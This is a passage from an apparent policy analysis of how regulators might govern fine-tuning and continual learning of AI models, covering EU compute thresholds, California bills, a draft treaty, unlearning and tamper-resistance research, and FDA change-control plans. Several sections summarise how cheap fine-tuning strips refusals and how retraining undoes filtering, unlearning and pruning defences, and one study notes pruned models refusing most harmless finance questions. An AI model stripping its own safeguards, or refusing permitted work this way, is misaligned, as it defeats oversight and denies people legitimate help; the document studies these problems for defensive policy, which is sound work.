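The amount of compute depends partly on which operations the regulator chooses to count. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must include the operations used to generate any private training data, even data it later discards. Suppose a model writes 100 answers of equal length and the modifier trains on the best ten. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight and training on one takes about six, so the total is proportional to 100 × 2 + 10 × 6 = 260. If the original model doesn't have systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that contributes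 directly to changing the weights, which would apparently make the total 60.

When a modified model learns from a stronger model's outputs, the guidelines leave out the compute used to train the stronger model. This matters because, as Yue and colleagues found, such learning can widen the range of problems a model solves. The modifier would count, at most, the compute used to generate private examples, and not the much larger amount used to create the model that generated them.

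The estimates can also be imprecise, since the Commission accepts an error of 30%. If a modifier overestimated the original model's compute by 30% and underestimated its own by 30%, a reported share of 20% could really be 37%.

### California's rules and a draft treaty

*California SB 53* (2025) uses a fixed total. It defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A company with a model at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations would cross the line by adding 2 × 10²⁴, about 2% more. Under the European rule, a downstream modifier could make the same addition without becoming a provider.

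People who make small changes to a model also seem to fall outside the Californian law. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the 10²⁶ test. A hobbyist who downloads a frontier model and trains it for an afternoon does not clearly fit that definition, although the wording leaves some room for argument because the test counts the computing used in the original training run.

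Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report before releasing a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", by compute or otherwise. It requires these large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide what counts, so each company largely sets its own standard. A federal bill from July 2026, the US House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), also counts later fine-tuning towards 10²⁶.

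An earlier California bill, SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act* (2024), would have set a threshold for fine-tuning itself. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

SB 1047 treated even smaller changes to a model as a possible risk. The original developer would have had to describe how its tests dealt with "post-training modification", which the bill defined as changing a model's capabilities by any means, including giving it tools or data, removing its safeguards or combining it with other software. But one part of the bill's definition of a derivative model covered fine-tuning that stayed below the compute threshold and cost more than $10 million, so a copy fine-tuned for $100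 seems to fall outside that part. This may have been a drafting mistake, but it would have left out the cheapest ways of removing a safeguard.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that wants to halt work towards superintelligence. Its 2025 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban outright any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training above 10²³ FLOP. The separate cap on post-training would let people keep adapting existing models but stop them from using "adaptation" to get around the ban on large training runs.

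The table converts four limits into the amount of text needed to reach them, for a model with 70 billion weights that originally trained on 15 trillion tokens.

| Limit on later training | FLOP | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| European rule, original compute known | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 5 trillion |
| European fallback, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | 79 billion |
| April 2025 European draft, ordinary models | 3.3 × 10²¹ | 7.9 billion |
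| MIRI draft, post-training cap | 10²³ | 240 billion |

Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens uses far less compute than any of these limits. Even MIRI's draft treaty, which is meant to stop the development of superintelligence, would let someone remove a model's refusals this way unless another rule forbade it. The draft would also restrict some AI research, since better methods could produce more capable models within the same compute limits.

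### Small runs with large effects

The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. It is an even worse proxy for tendencies and safeguards. Qi and colleagues made GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with most harmful requests by fine-tuning it on only ten short conversations. If such conversations averaged 500 tokens, and a model with 70 billion weights went through them ten times, the training would use about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, roughly 160 million times less than a third of 10²⁵.

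Harm also does not increase steadily with training. The models that Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained were generally less safe after two passes through the data than after five, so a limit on the number of passes could increase harm. A company that used half of a model's original training compute to teach it Europe's smaller languages would become a provider even if the model gained no dangerous capability.

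Compute should predict capabilities better, since larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. But cheap improvements to a finished model can raise its capabilities as much as a great deal of extra training would. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) measured this effect as a compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores 50% on a test, and an otherwise similar one trained with compute C′ scores 60%. If a technique raises the first model's score to 60%, the technique's compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

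"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" reviews techniques such as better prompts, access to tools, choosing the best of several answers and training on generated data. Most improved test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training. A fivefold increase adds 400% of the original compute, 12 times what the European rule allows, but a modifier could get the same gain with a thirtieth of the permitted amount or less. Techniques that only change the prompt or add a tool use no training compute.

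The study took these figures from published results on models from 2023 and earlier, and the gains varied with the task. Developers have since built some of these techniques into their models before release, so users today may gain less from adding them. But the study shows why counting a modifier's operations can badly underestimate the improvement.

Later work trained far fewer weights. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train 13 numbers, which together take up 26 bytes. This brought a Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion weights to 91% accuracy on school maths problems. Fixed tables spread the effects of the 13 numbers across the model, so training them still changes the behaviour of much of the network.

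The model had probably learned most of the necessary maths in pretraining, and the training made it use that knowledge more reliably, so the experiment doesn't show that 13 numbers can hold a new body of knowledge. When the researchers trained on worked examples instead, they needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger for the same performance. Still, a rule that exempted adapters below a certain size would exempt this kind of improvement, and a small adapter might also improve a dangerous skill that a model already partly has.

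The amount of training also looks very different when measured by weights trained than when measured by operations. To train even a tiny adapter, a program must run the full model and trace the errors back through it. It skips calculating adjustments for the fixed weights, which reduces the work from about six operations per weight per token to about four. Training an adapter with 0.4% as many weights as the model therefore takes about two-thirds of the compute of full fine-tuning.

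As training methods improve, any fixed number of training operations becomes a less meaningful threshold. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had been trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If California counts operations in the same way, those models were not "frontier models" under SB 53.

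Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude models' training compute had typically been too high. This is a problem for the one-third rule, which lets modifiers estimate the original model's training compute when they can't obtain the figure. Someone who thinks a model used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP when it used 3 × 10²⁵ will set the threshold at 3 × 10²⁵ and could double the model's training compute before reaching it. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two views are compatible, since a company can use enormous amounts of compute to discover a method that others can then apply with little. The European guidelines don't count compute that contributes only by teaching researchers lessons.

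### Measuring how far the weights move

A regulator might prefer to measure the result of training and ask how far the weights have moved. If the original weights are θ₀ and the new ones θ₁, the usual distance is

‖θ₁ − θ₀‖ = √(sum of the squared changes in all weights)

Anyone with both versions of a model can calculate the size of the change between them without relying on the modifier's account of the training. But this measure treats all changes of the same size as equally important, whatever they do to the model's behaviour.

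A small change to a model's weights can be more dangerous than a larger one. Suppose a model has one weight, a. It gives each request a danger score x and refuses when ax is greater than 1. Ordinary requests score at most 0.9 and harmful ones score 1.01. With a = 1, the model answers the ordinary requests and refuses the harmful ones. Raising a from 1 to 1.1 changes none of these decisions, because 0.9 × 1.1 is still below 1. Lowering a from 1 to 0.98 is a change one fifth as large, but it makes the model answer every request, because 1.01 × 0.98 is also below 1.

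Larger networks pose a further problem because very different weights can produce identical behaviour. In many of them, one weight can be made ten times larger and a later weight ten times smaller without changing any output. Someone modifying a model could rescale weights this way to make a trivial change look huge, or an honest programmer could do it for technical reasons.

Measuring the distance between two sets of weights might help to detect that someone has changed a model, although comparing the two files would be simpler. To estimate harm, an inspector would need to know which direction the weights moved in and how that changes the model's behavior, which requires testing the model or understanding its internal workings. If the system learns through stored text, its weights don't change, so the distance is zero.

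### Many small updates

The European rule is particularly hard to apply to a model that someone updates continually. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines do not specify whether a modifier must add successive changes together. Orrick advises modifiers to keep a running total in case they must.

Suppose a company updates another developer's model every five hours, as Cursor has sometimes done with Composer, and each update uses 0.02% of the original compute, far less than a third. If the compute from all the updates is added together, the company becomes a provider after 347 days, because of an update that may be no different from the previous one. If each update is counted separately, the company can keep updating the model indefinitely without becoming a provider.

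Adding training runs together would at least prevent a modifier from avoiding the rule by splitting one large run into many small ones. But the total wouldn't identify which update did the damage. If the model learned something harmful on the third day, the company wouldn't reach the threshold for almost another year. By the time it had to document its changes, it might have replaced the version that users complained about.

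Orrick also notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines specifies who must make sure that a modification below the threshold complies with the Act. The original provider seems to remain responsible unless the modifier sells the model under its own name. But the Act doesn't require the modifier to tell the original provider about the change. Orrick suggests that providers use contracts to require reports, gain audit rights and restrict certain kinds of fine-tuning. Developers of open-weight models have less freedom to do this, because they can lose the Act's open-source exemptions if their licences restrict modification beyond proportionate safety terms.

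### What a threshold can do

Compute thresholds are easier to plan for and to check than the alternatives. A company can calculate its planned compute before training begins, so it knows which duties will apply. An auditor can check the company's figures against cloud bills and processor records without reading the company's private data. By contrast, a company might learn whether its fine-tuning had caused emergent misalignment only after finishing the work, and only if it chose suitable tests.

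California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's main definitions every year from 2027. In its recommendations, the department must consider how early a developer can tell whether the law applies, how simple that is to determine and whether outsiders can verify it. Any replacement for compute would have to meet these criteria reasonably well, and a test of dangerous capabilities may be hard to run early or simply.

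A high threshold also spares small companies. The European Commission says in its published FAQ that most fine-tuning will not make a company subject to a provider's duties. A dentist who trains a model to write appointment reminders, for example, doesn't have to produce a technical file for it. A threshold low enough to cover training on the ten conversations used by Qi and colleagues would cover practically every fine-tuning job in Europe, and regulators could examine only a tiny fraction of them.

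The thresholds mainly decide who has to document and assess a model. For that purpose, it is reasonable to assume that a company using a third of the original compute has the money and staff to do the paperwork and knows things about the new training that the original provider doesn't. The rule fails only when someone takes "below the threshold" to mean "safe", which the guidelines do not state.

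In principle, the Commission could act against a small but dangerous modification, because its underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and compute is only an indication of that. Removing the refusals from an advanced model with dangerous knowledge could plausibly meet that test and take only a few processor-hours. However, the Commission says in its answers to common questions that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. A small company that relied on this sentence would have reason to object if the Commission later applied the broader test. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice would ultimately decide.

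## Can a model be built to learn some things and not others?

Limits on data and compute apply to the training process. A developer could instead try to build the limit into the model, so that a customer could teach it tax law or Portuguese but not how to make a virus more contagious. If that worked, a law could require the design and leave customers free to train as they liked. Researchers have tried several designs, and all of them have run into difficulty because useful and dangerous skills have a lot in common.

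### How far the skills overlap

A programmer can't reliably repair a security flaw without understanding how someone could exploit it. If a system administrator can use a model to learn what an update fixes, an attacker can use it to learn what is still broken on machines without the update. GLM 5.3, for example, turned Firefox's published fixes into working attacks. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) gives a similar example from biology, where the knowledge needed to manufacture vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to develop biological weapons.

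Skills also carry over between subjects. Roland and colleagues trained small models on children's stories with certain topics left out. One model never saw stories about deadlines, yet it predicted the text of such stories as well as an ordinary model that had completed 65% of its training. It had presumably learned most of what it needed, such as grammar and plot, from the other stories.

Removing one kind of knowledge from a model can weaken other abilities in ways that are hard to foresee. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) removed cybersecurity knowledge from Google's Gemma 4, and its score on school maths problems fell from 71.4% to 53.6%. A version that also went through further general training scored 69.9%.

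The overlap sets the price of blocking one skill while permitting another. Let g be the change to the weights that improves the useful skill fastest, and h the change that improves the dangerous skill fastest. A small step along g also improves the dangerous skill whenever g · h is positive. To prevent this, a developer could remove the part of g that lies along h:

g′ = g − (g · h / ‖h‖²) h

A small step along g′ leaves the dangerous skill unchanged but improves the useful skill only 1 − cos²θ times as much as a step along g would, where θ is the angle between g and h. If the skills have little in common and cos θ is 0.1, the model keeps 99% of the improvement. If they are close and cos θ is 0.9, it keeps 19%.

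### Leaving the material out of pretraining

The simplest approach is to leave the dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on either ordinary or filtered web text. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, such as "pathogen". The strict version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total. A milder version passed the flagged documents from the last phase of pretraining to a small classifier and kept those it labeled harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute, and the models trained on filtered text did as well as the unfiltered baseline on tests unrelated to biology.

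The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the omitted subjects, using 305 million tokens of scientific text. The models were still resistant to this training after 10,000 steps, whereas safeguards added to finished models had typically failed within a few hundred. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't give them the knowledge either.

The attack was small in absolute terms, using about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training and running for 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power. Even the text they used, a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material, came from a project that spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests.

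The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the relevant abstract was in the context window. They also tested circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of a dangerous subject. Models with this safeguard resisted answering even when given the abstract, but fine-tuning combined with the abstract defeated every defence in the study.

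O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can give a model a search tool can also search without the model, so the model may add little. This is less reassuring when the person can find a relevant paper but can't understand it.

Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for removing tendencies. Other researchers had removed toxic text from pretraining data and found that their models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because specialist knowledge is precise and comes from few documents, while a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to try to help with a crime. If so, a developer can keep the details of virus engineering out of a model by filtering its training data, but can't make the model honest by filtering out every lie.

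A filter that works on whole documents has to discard a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 44% of what O'Brien's team flagged as hazardous was hazardous. Documents that pass the filter can still contain dangerous fragments, and models can learn from fragments. GPT-2, for example, learned some basic French from quotations in English web pages.

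Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed single tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Their models were too small to have dangerous capabilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. At 1.8 billion weights, the filtered model was so poor at medical text that an ordinary model could match it with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When they filtered whole documents, an ordinary model needed about 1/30 of the compute to match the result. The token-filtered model scored near chance on medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, but the largest model was much smaller than commercial models.

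Removing more medical text did reduce the models' knowledge of biology somewhat, though less when the filter worked on tokens. To apply the method to an existing model, the developer would have to train it again from the start.

### Keeping the knowledge in removable weights

A developer may want to keep the dangerous knowledge available to some customers, such as a vaccine laboratory. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) proposes controlling which weights each training example can change, so that a chosen part of the network holds a chosen kind of knowledge. The developer can then delete that part later.

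Shilov and colleagues, working with Anthropic, developed a version called selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to confine its knowledge of biology to a small slice of each layer. Articles labelled as biology changed only the weights in the slice. For some articles on other subjects, the researchers switched the slice off, so the rest of the network had to learn to work without it. All other articles trained the whole network as usual. After training, the researchers set the weights in the slice to zero.

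Reteaching the model biology then took 92 million tokens of biology text. A model trained with a strict filter, which had also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science, needed the same amount. After RMU, a common method for making a finished model "unlearn" a subject, reteaching took only 13 million tokens. Selective masking slowed general learning by about 6%.

Its main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. In another experiment, researchers trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish, intending to remove the Spanish later, and left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they removed the slice of weights that held Spanish, the model knew roughly as much Spanish as it would have learned from ordinary training on 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish it had read. Once the slice held some Spanish, further Spanish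 text mostly changed the slice, whether or not it was labelled.

Roland and colleagues extended the idea to four removable modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The provider can switch each module on or off separately, so one training run yields 16 versions of the model. A vaccine laboratory could get a version with virology but not nuclear physics. For models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, the results came close to those of separately filtered models, which together took five times as much training compute.

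Their retraining test was mild, at about half a million tokens per subject, and they haven't studied how well the separation holds up through the training that later turns a raw model into an assistant. They also warn that if a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a useful one, perhaps no method can separate them cleanly.

### Removing knowledge from a finished model

The methods of Shilov's and Roland's teams require training from scratch, but Jin and colleagues worked with three open-weight models that were already trained. These models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each layer contains many blocks of weights, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Jin and colleagues added eight new experts to every layer and trained the models to send text about dangerous subjects mainly to these. They then deleted the new experts and used RMU to suppress the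 dangerous knowledge that remained.

The researchers trained the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, excluding life-science material, to see whether the knowledge would return. The table gives the models' scores on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, before and after this training. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Treatment | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
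|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2 → 84.0 | 83.4 → 84.5 | 78.9 → 78.8 |
| RMU alone, tuned separately | 44.1 → 78.3 | 37.4 → 82.0 | 29.2 → 60.8 |
| New experts deleted, then training | 32.4 → 63.0 | 29.6 → 64.6 | 33.6 → 55.7 |
| Training with new experts attached, then deletion | 32.4 → 42.8 | 29.6 → 55.0 | 33.6 → 41.3 |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the last row, where the knowledge came back least. But only a developer who still has the extra experts can train a model that way. The row above shows the situation of someone who downloads the stripped model. There, Qwen3.5 rose from 32.4% to 63.0% even though nobody deliberately trained it on biology.

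Deleting the experts lowered Qwen3.5's score to 62.9%, and RMU then lowered it further. Later training returned the score almost exactly to its pre-RMU level, and the same happened with Intern-S2. In these two models, ordinary training seems to have undone RMU's suppression but not the deletion. Much of the dangerous knowledge had never moved into the new experts, so deleting them left a lot for later training to recover.

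The deletion also removed useful knowledge. Biology and health make up 15% of the questions on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, but accounted for 57% to 75% of the stripped models' losses on the test. Intern-S2 scored 68.2% on those subjects after deletion and RMU, compared with 85.8% after RMU alone. A law that required this kind of removal would make the public version a worse tutor for medical students.

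### Training models to resist retraining

Some researchers have tried to make a finished model hard to retrain for harmful tasks. In one common method, a program repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model on harmful data. It then adjusts the model's starting weights so that the model does worse on harmful tasks after the attack, while other training preserves its ordinary skills.

Such defences have proved easy to undo. O'Brien and colleagues report that, in later evaluations, several hundred training steps, and often fewer, were consistently enough to undo existing defences. They left out TAR, a well-known defence, because it was expensive and delicate, and because earlier tests found that it made models less fluent and damaged unrelated capabilities. One likely reason these defences fail is that the developer can simulate only some attacks. A real attacker can use different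 data or a different size of training step, and can try again after a failure.

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) takes a different route and tries to weaken the signal that training sends to selected weights. For the units it targets, this signal is

c φ′(u) h

where h is the input to the unit, u is the weighted sum of that input, φ′(u) measures how strongly the unit's output responds to u, and c covers the rest of the network. At u = 0, φ′(u) is 0.5. At u = −10 its size is about 0.0004, so the signal is more than 1,000 times weaker. The method trains the model so that forbidden material pushes u far below zero in the selected units, and further training on that material then has little effect through them.

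The formula covers only those units. An attacker who has the weights could train other parts of the model, attach an adapter elsewhere or edit the sealed units directly. Useful material that produces the same low values of u would also become harder to learn, so this design still has the problem of overlapping skills.

### A fixed core with a small part that changes

Because an adapter leaves the original weights alone, deleting it restores the tested model exactly and makes mistakes easy to undo.

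Roland and colleagues also tested adapters as an alternative to their removable modules. They trained a core model without the four specialist subjects, froze it and trained an adapter for each subject. Used one at a time, the adapters worked about as well as the modules, but combining several generally made the model worse. Roland and colleagues caution that adapters may be too small to hold what a model would learn from much more text.

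But freezing the core doesn't freeze the model's behaviour, as the experiment that trained only 13 numbers showed. Some methods therefore also restrict the direction of an adapter's changes. Safe LoRA, which Chia-Yi Hsu and colleagues published in 2024, compares a model's weights before and after its safety training. The difference indicates the directions in which that training moved the weights. If an adapter's change to a layer points too far away from those directions, Safe LoRA keeps only the part that lies along them.

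Suppose a model has only two weights, safety training moved them in the direction (1, 0), and a customer's adapter would change them by (3, 4). The cosine of the angle between the two changes is 3/5 = 0.6. If the developer requires at least 0.7, the method replaces (3, 4) with (3, 0), and the model loses whatever it would have learned about the customer's task from the change to the second weight.

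A change of (−3, 0) also lies along the safety direction, so projection alone would allow it, even though it moves the model straight back towards its state before safety training. The method is therefore better suited to protecting an honest customer from accidental damage than to stopping an attacker, who could train a downloaded model without it.

### Cutting out the weights behind harmful answers

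The strongest evidence that something dangerous can be separated from the rest of a model concerns compliance with harmful requests. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights that a model needs to write harmful answers. They gave each weight W the score

W × ∂L/∂W

where L measures how unlikely the model finds a harmful answer and ∂L/∂W is the rate at which L changes with W. Setting W to zero changes L by roughly minus this score. If W is 0.2 and the rate is −3, the score is −0.6, and removing the weight raises L by about 0.6, so the harmful answer becomes less likely. The researchers selected the weights with the most negative scores, spared those that also mattered for harmless tasks, and set the rest of the selection to zero. This is called pruning.

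The researchers pruned at most about 0.001% of the weights, or 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Harmful answers became much rarer, even after the researchers disabled the models' refusals. The pruned models then often produced gibberish instead of instructions. Pruning based only on requests for malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, which suggests that different kinds of harmful answers depend partly on the same weights.

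Orgad and colleagues also tested whether the effect persists after benign fine-tuning. They fine-tuned pruned and unpruned models on Dolly, a dataset that had weakened safeguards in Qi and colleagues' experiments. They then scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where 1 is a fully harmful and useful answer.

| Model | Unpruned, after fine-tuning | Pruned, after fine-tuning | Reduction |
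|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.300 | 0.036 | 88.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.204 | 0.083 | 59.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.224 | 0.153 | 31.8% |

Pruning helped every model, but it helped the largest much less. In a separate test without fine-tuning, the unpruned Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.095 on plain English requests and the pruned version scored 0.013. One pass through a harmless dataset therefore seems to have left the pruned model more likely to do harm than the unpruned model was before any fine-tuning. The study covered only three models from two families, so it can't show whether the protection generally weakens with size. In the tests without fine-tuning, larger Qwen models were easier to prune cleanly.

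Deliberate retraining did more to undo the pruning. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, although some of these answers copied the form of harmful instructions without the substance. The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain their dangers. Pruning had made them worse at writing harmful answers but left most of their knowledge in place.

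Orgad and colleagues tried to prune factual knowledge in the same way, using trivia questions, but couldn't isolate it. As the models forgot facts, their ability to write harmful answers declined at roughly the same rate. General trivia is a much broader target than virology, so this result doesn't rule out removing a narrow subject. But it suggests that compliance with harmful requests is easier to separate from a model's other abilities than knowledge is.

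Even removing compliance had side effects. After pruning, Llama refused 70.1% of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2.3%. The two Qwen models usually answered, but often apologised first. Models learn to refuse some financial requests, such as those about insider trading, and the pruning apparently also affected how they responded to legitimate questions on similar topics.

Orgad and colleagues came closest to building a model that can learn one thing and not another. They looked for weights that contribute to emergent misalignment, pruned them from the original model and trained it on bad medical, financial or sports advice. The models still learned to give the bad advice, but they misbehaved much less on other subjects. In Nadaf's experiment, by contrast, preventing the wider misbehaviour had also prevented the model from learning the narrow lesson. If a customer's training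 data contain mistakes, this kind of pruning could protect the customer from at least the broadest consequences.

### When the model keeps learning

All these designs become harder to maintain if the model learns while in use, because users will supply some of what its developer left out. Suppose a service learns from 10 billion tokens of conversation a day, and one token in a thousand concerns the omitted subject. The model would train on 10 million tokens about that subject a day, and within about a month would pass the 305 million that O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack. Biology students asking for help with coursework might be enough to cause this, without anyone intending it.

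One way is to limit how much the model can change. A strict limit on the size of an adapter should keep out knowledge better than it protects refusals, since a tiny adapter can't store a virology textbook. Small size, which Roland and colleagues list as a drawback of adapters, would be an advantage here. The limit would have to cover everything the model had learned since its last full test. Otherwise, a company could add knowledge indefinitely by merging each day's adapter into the core and starting a new one.

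Another option is to fix all the weights and let the system learn only through notes that a reviewer can read and delete. But a model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information in its context window, so the protection would depend entirely on what the notes contained. O'Brien and colleagues see this ability as a possible benefit for hosted models, because a provider could keep specialist material in a separate library and open it only to trusted users.

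If the weights must change, the provider can at least make the changes reversible by storing the core and each day's adapter separately. If it finds a problem, it can return to an earlier version, but the model then loses anything useful it has learned since. Reversal also does not undo harm that occurred before anyone noticed the problem.

Jin's results suggest that the provider could lose less by leaving the removable experts attached while the model learns, so that they absorb most of the dangerous material, and serving the public a version without them. In cybersecurity this worked well for Qwen3.5, whose score on the hazardous-knowledge test was 28.2% before further training and 27.3% after it. In biology, however, all three models' scores rose by 8 to 25 points. Each result comes from a single run on data the researchers had already cleared of life-science material, and a busy service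 could process that much text in an hour. Nobody has shown that the separation would last through months of daily updates.

### What a law could require of the design

A legislature could reasonably require developers of new models to filter out specified material before pretraining. Filtering costs little compared with training, and several large developers already do some of it. But O'Brien and colleagues found that none of these companies had explained precisely what it removed, how much it removed, or how it checked the results. A law could require developers to disclose this information even if it let them choose their own filters.

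The law could also set a standard for results instead of prescribing a method. For example, a model might have to stay below a given score on a hazardous-knowledge test even after being fine-tuned on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The standard should also cover ordinary fine-tuning, since Jin's stripped models looked safe until they underwent it. For systems that learn in use, the law could require a fixed core, a separate record of what has changed and the ability to restore an earlier version.

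No current design could meet a requirement that a model be unable to learn a forbidden subject. In the best results, relearning takes more data and effort, which may be enough to stop a casual user but not a well-funded one. A requirement to omit knowledge also would not stop a model from using information that a user supplies in the conversation, and it would do little to prevent tendencies such as deception. Regulators could not apply it to open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

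Requiring any particular architecture would be premature. Selective masking has worked in a model with 254 million weights, and Roland's modules have worked in models with up to 5 billion, but leading commercial models are far larger. The researchers mostly measured how well their models predicted text or answered multiple-choice questions, which are quite different tasks from carrying out an attack or growing a virus.

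A mandate would probably work best for a narrow subject that few customers need, such as methods for making viruses spread more easily. The few laboratories with a good reason to study that subject could apply for a version of the model that includes it. Cybersecurity is a much worse candidate, because every company that writes software needs help finding flaws in its own code, and a model that has never learned how attackers exploit such flaws will miss many of them.

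## Can a regulator approve learning in advance, within limits?

A developer who cannot build a limit into a model could still agree on one with a regulator. Before release, the developer would describe how the model will change, how far it may change and which tests each new version must pass. The regulator would approve this description, called a change plan, along with the product. This approach is most developed in medicine, because software that analyzes scans or monitors vital signs needs regular updates, and a bad update could kill someone.

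### From frozen algorithms to change plans

The early AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised typically used "locked" algorithms, which stay the same until the manufacturer changes them. A significant change required a new application.

González, Fuchs and colleagues (2024) explain in *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* that a locked model that reads scans can lose accuracy when a hospital buys a new scanner, changes scanner settings or starts to serve different patients. The manufacturer could retrain the model on recent scans, but reapproval was slow and expensive, so outdated models stayed in use. In July 2023, only seven of the 35 European certification bodies on one tracking list were offering audits within a year.

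In April 2019 the FDA proposed to review some future changes to a device together with the original version. Later that year, in *Science*, Boris Babic and colleagues described what they called the "update problem". A device may go out of date if the regulator authorises only the version it has examined, but if the regulator lets the device keep learning, patients may end up with a version that no regulator has examined. Babic and colleagues urged regulators to prioritise monitoring the risks of devices in use.

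Congress wrote change plans into law in December 2022. A manufacturer with an FDA-approved plan can make the changes in it without applying again. The FDA explained what a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and kept the same three-part structure when it reissued the guidance under the same title in August 2025. The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) that the plans are available for all three main routes by which devices reach the US market.

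### What a change plan contains

A plan begins with a description of modifications, which lists each change the manufacturer intends to make. The FDA recommends that the plan list a small number of changes, each specific enough to test. Changes can combine, so a plan with five optional changes allows 2⁵ = 32 possible versions of the device.

The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect new data, retrain the model, test each change and release the update. The manufacturer has to keep the test data separate from the training data and set its acceptance criteria in advance. If a new version fails and the manufacturer can't trace the failure to a cause outside the plan, it records the failure and doesn't release that version. The protocol also explains how the manufacturer will inform users and monitor the device afterwards. The FDA suggests that manufacturers consider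 when to return devices to an earlier version.

The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each individual change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect.

A plan can cover improvements in performance, new sources of the same kind of data (such as another make of scanner) and some limited changes in use, such as retraining for a subgroup of the patients the device is already approved for. It cannot change the device's intended use. The FDA also thinks it could seldom judge in advance whether a device would remain safe for a new medical condition or a new group of patients.

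The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. If a manufacturer departs from the plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can go to court to seize it or stop its sale. Changing the plan usually requires another application.

### One update to a patient monitor

The guidance describes a hypothetical intensive-care monitor. It analyses signals such as heart activity, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when it detects that a patient is becoming unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as the new version still catches real emergencies about as often as the original. The FDA leaves the figures blank, so suppose the original catches 90% of emergencies and the plan allows a loss of up to two percentage points.

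The manufacturer collects new recordings, retrains the model and runs the tests in the protocol. False alarms fall significantly, and the detection rate stays within the margin. The manufacturer then has to confirm that the plan lists this change and that it followed the protocol. Both are true, so it updates the labelling, tells the users, records the change and releases the new version without applying to the FDA.

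The choice of baseline matters when there are many updates. If the manufacturer compared each version only with the one before it, five updates that each lost 1.5 points would all pass and bring the detection rate down to 82.5%. The FDA therefore recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the most recent version. The second of those updates would fail because it would bring the rate to 87%, below the 88% limit.

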